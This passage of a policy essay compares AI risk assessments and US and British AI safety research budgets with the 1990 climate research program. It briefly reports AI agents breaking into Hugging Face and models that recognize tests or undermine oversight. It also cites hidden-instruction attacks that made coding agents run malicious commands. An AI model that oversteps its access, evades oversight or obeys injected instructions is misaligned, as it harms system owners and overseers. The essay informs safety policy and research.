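| IPCC, 1990 | Two UN bodies | How is the climate changing, with what effects and possible responses? | Several, including warming of 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade | Mostly, from published studies | Modelers helped judge their own models |
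| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Governments at the Bletchley summit | What can general-purpose AI do, what are its risks, and how can people manage them? | No estimate of catastrophic risk | Partly, because companies hold much of the data | Several writers work on AI safety, and AI companies reviewed drafts |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | UN General Assembly | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military? | No estimate of catastrophic risk | Partly, for the same reason | Some members come from companies |
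| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | None | None | It has no method | Some signers run AI companies |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | None | None | None | It has no method | The organizer campaigns on the issue |

### What surveys of experts show

A survey can show disagreement that a signed statement hides. Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, replied. They gave three versions of a question about extinction to different groups of respondents.

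| Event | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, probably because mentioning a particular route to disaster made it easier to imagine. Since a change of wording can double the answer, the 5 percent figure is an opinion and not a measurement of the risk.

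The averages are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. About two-thirds also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents agreed very little on the size of the risk, but they widely agreed that it is not negligible. Even that agreement may not extend to everyone contacted, because 85 percent did not answer, and those who did may have been more interested in the question.

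Publishing papers on AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. In a 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

A later set of forecasts was also too cautious. Bengio and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75 percent by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The UN panel reported a top score of 88 percent in 2026. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of problems, but that is very unlikely to explain a four-year gap between the forecast and the result.

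The institute also asked how likely AI progress was to speed up so much that two years would bring as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. AI experts gave a median of 20 percent, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent. When the question assumed AI systems that outperform people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent. The two groups may therefore have disagreed partly about how soon AI would be good at research, which people can observe, and less about what would happen after that.

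### Looking for a number like climate sensitivity

Task length is the best answer so far to the objection that AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, have no physical quantity to estimate. METR gives AI agents software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds a set share of the time. In the studies that Bengio and colleagues used, leading systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and 80 percent of the time on tasks of about half an hour. The task length for a given success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months.

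If the length is T₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

T = T₀ × 2^(m/d)

For AI models to progress from tasks that take a skilled person half an hour to tasks that take a 40-hour week, the length of task they can finish must grow 80-fold, or double about 6.3 times. This takes about 44 months if the length doubles every seven months. The UN panel found that since October 2024 the doubling time had been closer to 4.6 months, which shortens the total to about 29 months. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the growth has continued.

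Task length has a clear unit and a method others can repeat. But the tasks used to measure it are nearly all in software, and they are tidier than real work, which usually involves incomplete information and other people.

More importantly, task length measures the cause of the problem, as does the concentration of carbon dioxide, which scientists could measure long before they agreed on its effects. Charney's panel then estimated how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause. Nobody can estimate harm from task length in the same way, because an agent that can work alone for a month may be perfectly obedient or may never have access to anything important.

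The computing power used to train models has the same limitation, and it has also proved hard to project. Bengio and colleagues write that training compute has grown about fivefold a year and would be some 3,000 times greater by 2030 if this continued. In the same chapter, they estimate that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, which is only three years of growth at that rate.

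Rates of misbehavior in tests come closer to measuring harm. According to the UN panel, attackers who hid instructions in documents tricked widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in 84 percent of attempts in the worst case. In studies of people using chatbots for their mental health, 9 percent of interactions contained harmful responses. These rates depend heavily on which prompts and attacks the researchers choose.

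Models may also detect that they are being tested, and evaluators don't yet know how much this distorts the results. The IPCC, by contrast, could calculate how much growing cities had distorted the temperature record.

Cyberattacks may offer the best chance of a usable number. In CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks, an AI agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, so success can be checked objectively. The best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year, and the surge in Firefox fixes suggests that agents have this ability outside tests too. A panel could ask a conditional question, as Charney's did: if anyone could use a model with a given score, how many more attacks would succeed, assuming defenders fixed flaws at their current speed? The answer would be rough, but the panel would avoid the hard question of which companies will release which models.

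The objection is therefore largely right about loss of control but much less so about cyberattacks. Meeting it would also require more from AI researchers than Charney's panel provided, since the panel estimated climate sensitivity, which is not by itself a measure of damage.

### An IPCC for AI?

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* that the world needed an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Most governments don't have the staff to evaluate advanced AI systems, and without a shared assessment, each may rely on whichever company or campaigner it hears from. The two assessments now do much of what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted.

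Speed is the most obvious problem. The IPCC takes years to complete each full assessment, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concede in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that even a yearly report is too slow for AI. They published one update in October 2025 and a second in November, and the UN panel plans short briefs between its annual reports. These updates and briefs should keep the facts fairly current, but it is less clear whether a large group can revise its judgments every few months and still review them properly.

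Access to evidence is a more serious problem because writing reports faster cannot solve it. Scientists anywhere could study the carbon dioxide record and build a climate model, but a few companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A panel that reviews published research will therefore learn about some dangers late. The International Panel's members want independent testing like that for drugs and aircraft, but neither they nor Bengio's group can require it.

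Another worry is that seeking consensus would hide disagreement, but the assessments have handled this well so far. Bengio's report states plainly that experts disagree about loss of control, and the UN panel does not expect every member to endorse every point.

Governments may also find these texts easier to ignore than an IPCC summary, which their own delegates approve. Both AI assessments gave up that approval for speed and independence, which was probably the right choice for now. If governments had to approve the text, American and Chinese delegates would have to agree on each sentence about systems their own companies are racing to build, and the text could easily be out of date before they finished.

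## From AI risk findings to a public research budget

After the climate assessments, US agencies wrote a ranked research plan and put their spending into a joint table, and then Congress passed a law. For AI, the law and the table came first. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2021 required OSTP to coordinate AI research, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee Republicans (2026), and agencies report their AI spending to Congress every year. But the government has no costed plan for AI safety research, and its table does not show how much it spends on that research.

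### Research plans without prices

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including academics, company researchers and officials, met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety research should cover. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined proposals from Bengio's assessment with research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government and others. It sorts the work into three stages: assessing risks, developing systems that behave as intended, and controlling them after release. These stages organize the field sensibly but do not rank the topics. The report also aims to include the topics that participants suggested, which made agreement easier and left little out.

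A second meeting, in May 2026, came closer to setting priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, picked out three needs that the past year had made critical:

- preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks and fake sexual images, and limiting the damage when prevention fails
- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download them and strip out their safeguards
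- testing and controlling models that recognize tests or undermine oversight

They also added a fourth area of research, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

Some of the priorities are specific enough to become projects. On biological weapons, for example, they include "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker can do, and better screening of commercial DNA orders. Contributors came from rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, which makes their agreement meaningful, though all the companies would gain from safety research that somebody else paid for. The list is meant to inform research funding, but it has no costs, and an official with half the necessary money could not use it to decide what to drop.

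Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, published its own research agenda on May 6, 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reports that the agenda prioritizes the use of AI in cyberattacks, AI's influence on people's opinions, preventing disruption to society, and keeping AI under human control.

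UK AISI's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has a useful method for turning a concern into a research project. The team sketches a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and looks for gaps in it. It then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. The institute's list of questions for outside researchers runs roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. UK AISI warns that the amount of detail on a topic doesn't indicate its importance, so this list isn't a ranking either.

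The US government's AI research plan, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), is outdated. It includes AI safety among its priorities. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite it to secure America's position as the world leader in AI, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. That July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new research plan. An audit in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations, but the administration does not seem to have published the new research plan.

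The directors of OMB and OSTP, the two offices that guided the climate program, send agencies a yearly memo on research priorities. For fiscal 2027 they put AI and quantum computing at the top, on the grounds that "American dominance is not guaranteed" (quoted in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities*, 2025). An agency could fund safety research under this heading, but it could just as easily fund research on faster chips.

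The lack of a costed plan has already caused trouble in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants more money for the government's AI testing center, admitted in June 2026 that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### An official table with no line for safety

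Under a 1991 law, a group of federal agencies known as NITRD reports its joint spending on computing research to Congress each year. The latest report, *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), also covers AI.

NITRD counts AI research much as the Committee on Earth Sciences counted global change research. One column lists dedicated AI research, which resembles the focused program. Agencies requested $1,834.0 million for it for fiscal 2026. A separate table lists the AI-related part of research on other subjects, such as robotics and supercomputers, which resembles the contributing programs and comes to $988.8 million. But NITRD includes both in its headline total of just over $2.8 billion.

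Neither table lists safety research separately. NITRD describes six areas of AI research but gives no funding amount for any of them. The first it describes is next-generation AI research to maintain American dominance. Safety research would mostly fall under two others, the security and resilience of AI systems (which includes making them easier to interpret and control) and standards and evaluation.

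The table also came too late to inform budget decisions. The president sent Congress the 2026 budget in May 2025, but NITRD published this supplement to the budget in May 2026, after Congress had set that year's funding for the NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By contrast, the first climate tables went to Congress with the budget.

By NITRD's figures, spending on AI research would fall by a third, from $4,191.3 million in 2025 to $2,822.8 million in 2026. NITRD explains that agencies usually spend more than they request in high-priority fields, and that they are also looking for savings. The first explanation is partly right, because Congress rejected the deep cuts the administration proposed for the NSF. The foundation's spending on dedicated AI research in 2026 is therefore probably closer to the 2025 estimate of $549.4 million than to the $412.0 million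 in the request.

### A trial budget for AI safety

Under the climate committee's rule, research would count as focused AI safety research if its main purpose is to find, measure or reduce dangers from AI systems. Research that began for other reasons but helps with safety would be classed as contributing.

The table applies this rule to four agencies for fiscal 2026, in millions of dollars. DARPA is the Defense Department's advanced research agency, and CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests advanced models.

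| Agency | Clearly focused on AI safety | All dedicated AI research, as requested | AI part of other research, as requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | up to 10.0, for CAISI (appropriated) | 47.8 | 6.3 |
| NSF | no separate figure | 412.0 | 104.7 |
| DARPA | no separate figure | 241.8 | none listed |
| Energy, including nuclear security | no separate figure | 395.6 | 135.3 |
| **Total** | **up to 10.0** | **1,097.2** | **246.3** |

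The first column is an appropriation and the other two are requests, so they should not be added together. An agency with no figure may still do safety research. According to Curl's index of the Action Plan, the plan recommended that DARPA work with the NSF and CAISI to start a program on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers. Under the rule, that program counts as focused if its purpose is to catch dangerous behavior and as contributing if its purpose is to give soldiers more dependable tools, though the same experiments could serve both purposes.

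Even CAISI is not a perfect fit. Under the Biden administration it was the AI Safety Institute, and its present name puts standards and innovation first. The total therefore depends almost entirely on what one decides to count:

| What counts as AI safety research | Total for 2026, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| CAISI only | up to 10 |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement | at least 55 |
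| NIST's, plus 5 percent of dedicated AI research at the NSF, DARPA and Energy | about 107 |
| NIST's, plus 20 percent of it | about 265 |
| All dedicated AI research, at every agency | 1,834 |
| All AI research that NITRD counts | 2,823 |

The 5 and 20 percent figures are illustrations, because no agency publishes the real share. The true total for focused research is probably in the middle four rows, and more likely near the top of them than the bottom. An official who wanted to announce a large increase could report the second row instead of the first, which would make the program appear more than five times as large without any new spending. NASA's transfers had a similar effect on the climate table in 1990.

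In the statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million. NITRD had put NIST's dedicated AI research in 2025 at $47.1 million, or $55.5 million with the AI part of its other work. Compared with those figures, the guaranteed increase for AI at NIST was at most about $8 million, and possibly nothing.

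For scale, CAISI's maximum is half of what the Energy Department spent on focused climate research in 1989, before allowing for inflation.

Other announcements can make the government's AI safety effort look larger than it is. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in the research it backs, although total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money is for using AI in science, and most of it would not count even toward the contributing programs for AI safety.

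### The money for 2027

Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The president asked for a 54 percent cut to the NSF, and the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion, a cut of nearly a fifth, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills in November. Its summary of *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion for the NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among several fields the money should support, but gives no figure for CAISI. The agencies are running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

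These disputes matter more to AI safety than any budget line labeled "safety" would. Cutting the NSF's dedicated AI research by a fifth from its 2025 level would remove about $110 million, eleven times CAISI's maximum funding. Some of that money would very likely have gone to university research on reliability and interpretability.

### What Britain spends

In 2023, the British government announced £100 million, about $125 million at the time, for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. This was initial funding for more than one year, so it can't be compared directly with an annual appropriation. Still, it was twelve times CAISI's maximum for 2026, and Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's.

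The institute also pays outside researchers through its Challenge Fund, which offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects, and it is well over half of CAISI's maximum.

A count of the whole US government would narrow the gap with Britain, because some research at the NSF and DARPA would qualify, while the British institute's budget is easy to find in one place. To test the newest models, a government needs a well-funded team with that as its job, and this is where Britain's advantage is clearest. Even so, UK AISI says in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that the gap between what AI can do and what safeguards can handle is growing fast.

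### Research in the AI bills

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to give CAISI a basis in law. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said that was not enough for everything the center would have to do. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's Republicans also list a withdrawn funding amendment from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, favored more than $20 million but put off the decision.

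The unanimous vote, like the Senate's 100 to 0 vote in 1990, proves little, because members could agree that the center should exist without agreeing on its size.

On the same day, the committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This program, a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI tools. Other bills that Roll Call lists would have NIST help people determine where digital content came from and run a voluntary program for tracking flaws in AI systems.

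Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a much broader draft, *The Great American AI Act*. It has a title on research, with sections on public data, federal grand challenges and shared facilities for testing AI. It would also require a report on the security of data centers, open-source software and model weights.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the proposed FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some House Democrats were asking the Speaker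 to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards.

### Who cites the assessments

The budget documents do not rely on the assessments of AI risk. NITRD ties its $2.8 billion to the Action Plan and mentions no assessment. In the House committee, Obernolte defended the research resource by arguing that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, and Subramanyam was responding to an event rather than an assessment.

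Even supporters of safety research have argued for funding on other grounds. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organized a letter asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. Its 26 signatories included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The letter mentions "potential risks", but its main arguments concern innovation, public trust and American competitiveness, and it cites neither the statement nor an assessment.

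This was probably good judgment about the audience. The first climate budget report didn't mention Charney's estimate either, but it drew on the scientists' planning studies. The Singapore Consensus could serve as a planning study for AI, but the official documents don't yet use it as one.

### Companies hold the models

Climate science in 1989 depended on public money, whereas AI companies pay for most research on advanced AI and decide who may examine their unreleased models. A skeptic could argue that a public budget would either duplicate the companies' work or subsidize firms that can easily afford the research.

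The British government answered this in its 2023 paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which pointed out that developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality. It also argued that only governments can run national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge, and that governments can't regulate well without understanding the technology better. An outside check can also be worth having even if it is much smaller than what it checks, just as an auditor doesn't need to spend as much as the company it audits.

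A research budget does not give independent experts the right to examine companies' AI models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want secure facilities where these experts can test models without exposing trade secrets. The government could fund the facilities, but companies would have to agree to provide the models or be required to by law. The government must also be able to hire people who understand these systems. Obernolte's bill limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could employ, and he withdrew an amendment to remove the limit.

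This difference weakens the comparison. The Global Change Research Act did not need to guarantee access to evidence because the agencies would collect it themselves. An AI research act without that guarantee might fund a lot of research on models that were already out of date.

### Eighteen months is a long time

Work on a president's budget starts about eighteen months before the fiscal year. At the rates reported by the two AI assessments, the length of software task that an AI agent can finish doubles every 4.6 to 7 months. Over eighteen months it grows by

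2^(18/7) ≈ 6 times, or 2^(18/4.6) ≈ 15 times.

An agency could therefore propose a study of one generation of models and receive the money after companies had replaced those models. If Congress passes appropriations late, the delay is longer, because agencies on stopgap funding generally can't start new projects. The first Earth Observing System satellite flew thirteen years after NASA's advisers recommended the system, which would be far too slow for studying a particular AI model.

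The questions change more slowly than the models, though. When the Singapore group revised its priorities after about a year, it kept all three of its original areas and added one. Problems such as how to test a model that recognizes when it is being tested will probably outlast any particular model. The British alignment team's theoretical problems may last longer still.

Congress can also fund an organization and let it choose what to test. The climate program's long-term measurements are a good model. A center that ran comparable tests on every major AI release would produce a record that became more valuable as models changed, provided it kept replacing tests that had become too easy. The rapid pace of AI development is therefore a good argument against detailed multiyear projects, but a fairly weak one against a permanent testing center with a stable budget.

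### No satellites to build

The climate program had the support of NASA, a powerful agency with a satellite project ready to fund. AI safety has nothing similar. CAISI is small, and testing AI models doesn't require equipment on the scale of satellites. Without a large agency that stands to gain, a good research plan may have to wait for funding, as climate research did for much of the 1980s.

The nearest equivalent is computing power, and the Energy Department is the agency most likely to provide it. The department requested $744.7 million for high-capability computing in 2026, more than half of the government's total for that category, and it has long experience with classified work. A secure national facility for testing advanced models would give the department a reason to support the program, and members of Congress could picture it more easily than a set of research grants.

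But big machines can crowd out cheaper work, as NASA's satellites did, and computers bought for AI safety could just as easily train more capable models. The National AI Research Resource, for example, is meant for AI research of every kind, so most of it would count as "contributing" at best under the focused and contributing rule.

Without an agency like NASA, an AI safety research program would probably be smaller. It might also be better balanced, since much AI safety research needs skilled people more than it needs a single expensive machine.

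### The harm has already started

Unlike warming in 1989, AI has already caused clear harm, including the July break-in, fake sexual images, and chatbots that encouraged vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. One could conclude that it is too late to found a research program and that governments should now enforce rules. The response to the ozone hole supports this view.

More research money would do little to prevent harms that occur because companies ignore methods they already have. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the science of preventing sexual abuse images of children as comparatively mature. They think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. They also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

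For other dangers, the incidents make research easier to defend, as drought and ozone loss did for the climate program. The break-in did not show how often other models would do the same, or which safeguards would stop them. Answering those questions requires experiments and companies' reports on their own failures. The incidents also do not show how likely a lasting loss of control is, so on that question AI research is still in much the same position as climate science was in 1979.

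The two kinds of harm therefore need different budgets. Where a tested remedy exists, public money is better spent on enforcement and on checking that companies use the remedy. Research funding should go first to problems without a reliable remedy, such as overseeing AI systems that other AI systems supervise.

### Could research again stand in for rules?

In 1990, politicians who disagreed about limiting emissions could still agree on a research budget. The Obernolte and Trahan draft could work in a similar way. It would give CAISI and the research resource a basis in law and stop states from enforcing many of their own AI laws. This preemption would last three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Members who want less regulation could accept the research to get the preemption, and members who want more safety work could make the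 opposite trade.

There are two good reasons to doubt that this repeats the climate bargain. First, the draft also contains safety provisions for the most advanced models, so it would replace some state rules with federal rules, not only with research. Second, the research money is too small to reassure anyone worried about the break-in. Bush could point to a program of about a billion dollars, while CAISI would get $20 million a year.

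The AI version could go further in one respect, though, because preemption would suspend laws that states have already passed, while the 1990 program took the place of emission limits that did not yet exist. Three years is also a short time for research, and half of it would pass before the first money arrived if new projects had to go through a full budget cycle.

The Singapore group, whose members would do much of the research, wrote that better methods would not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". Their warning is more credible because they stood to benefit from saying that more funding would solve the problem.

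Congress could reduce the danger by keeping the subjects in separate bills, as the House Science Committee did in June when it approved CAISI and the research resource on their own. If the two stay together, a clause against using research to delay action, like the one in the 1990 Act, would be weak protection. A stronger clause would end the preemption early if Congress failed to fund the center or if companies refused to let it test their models.
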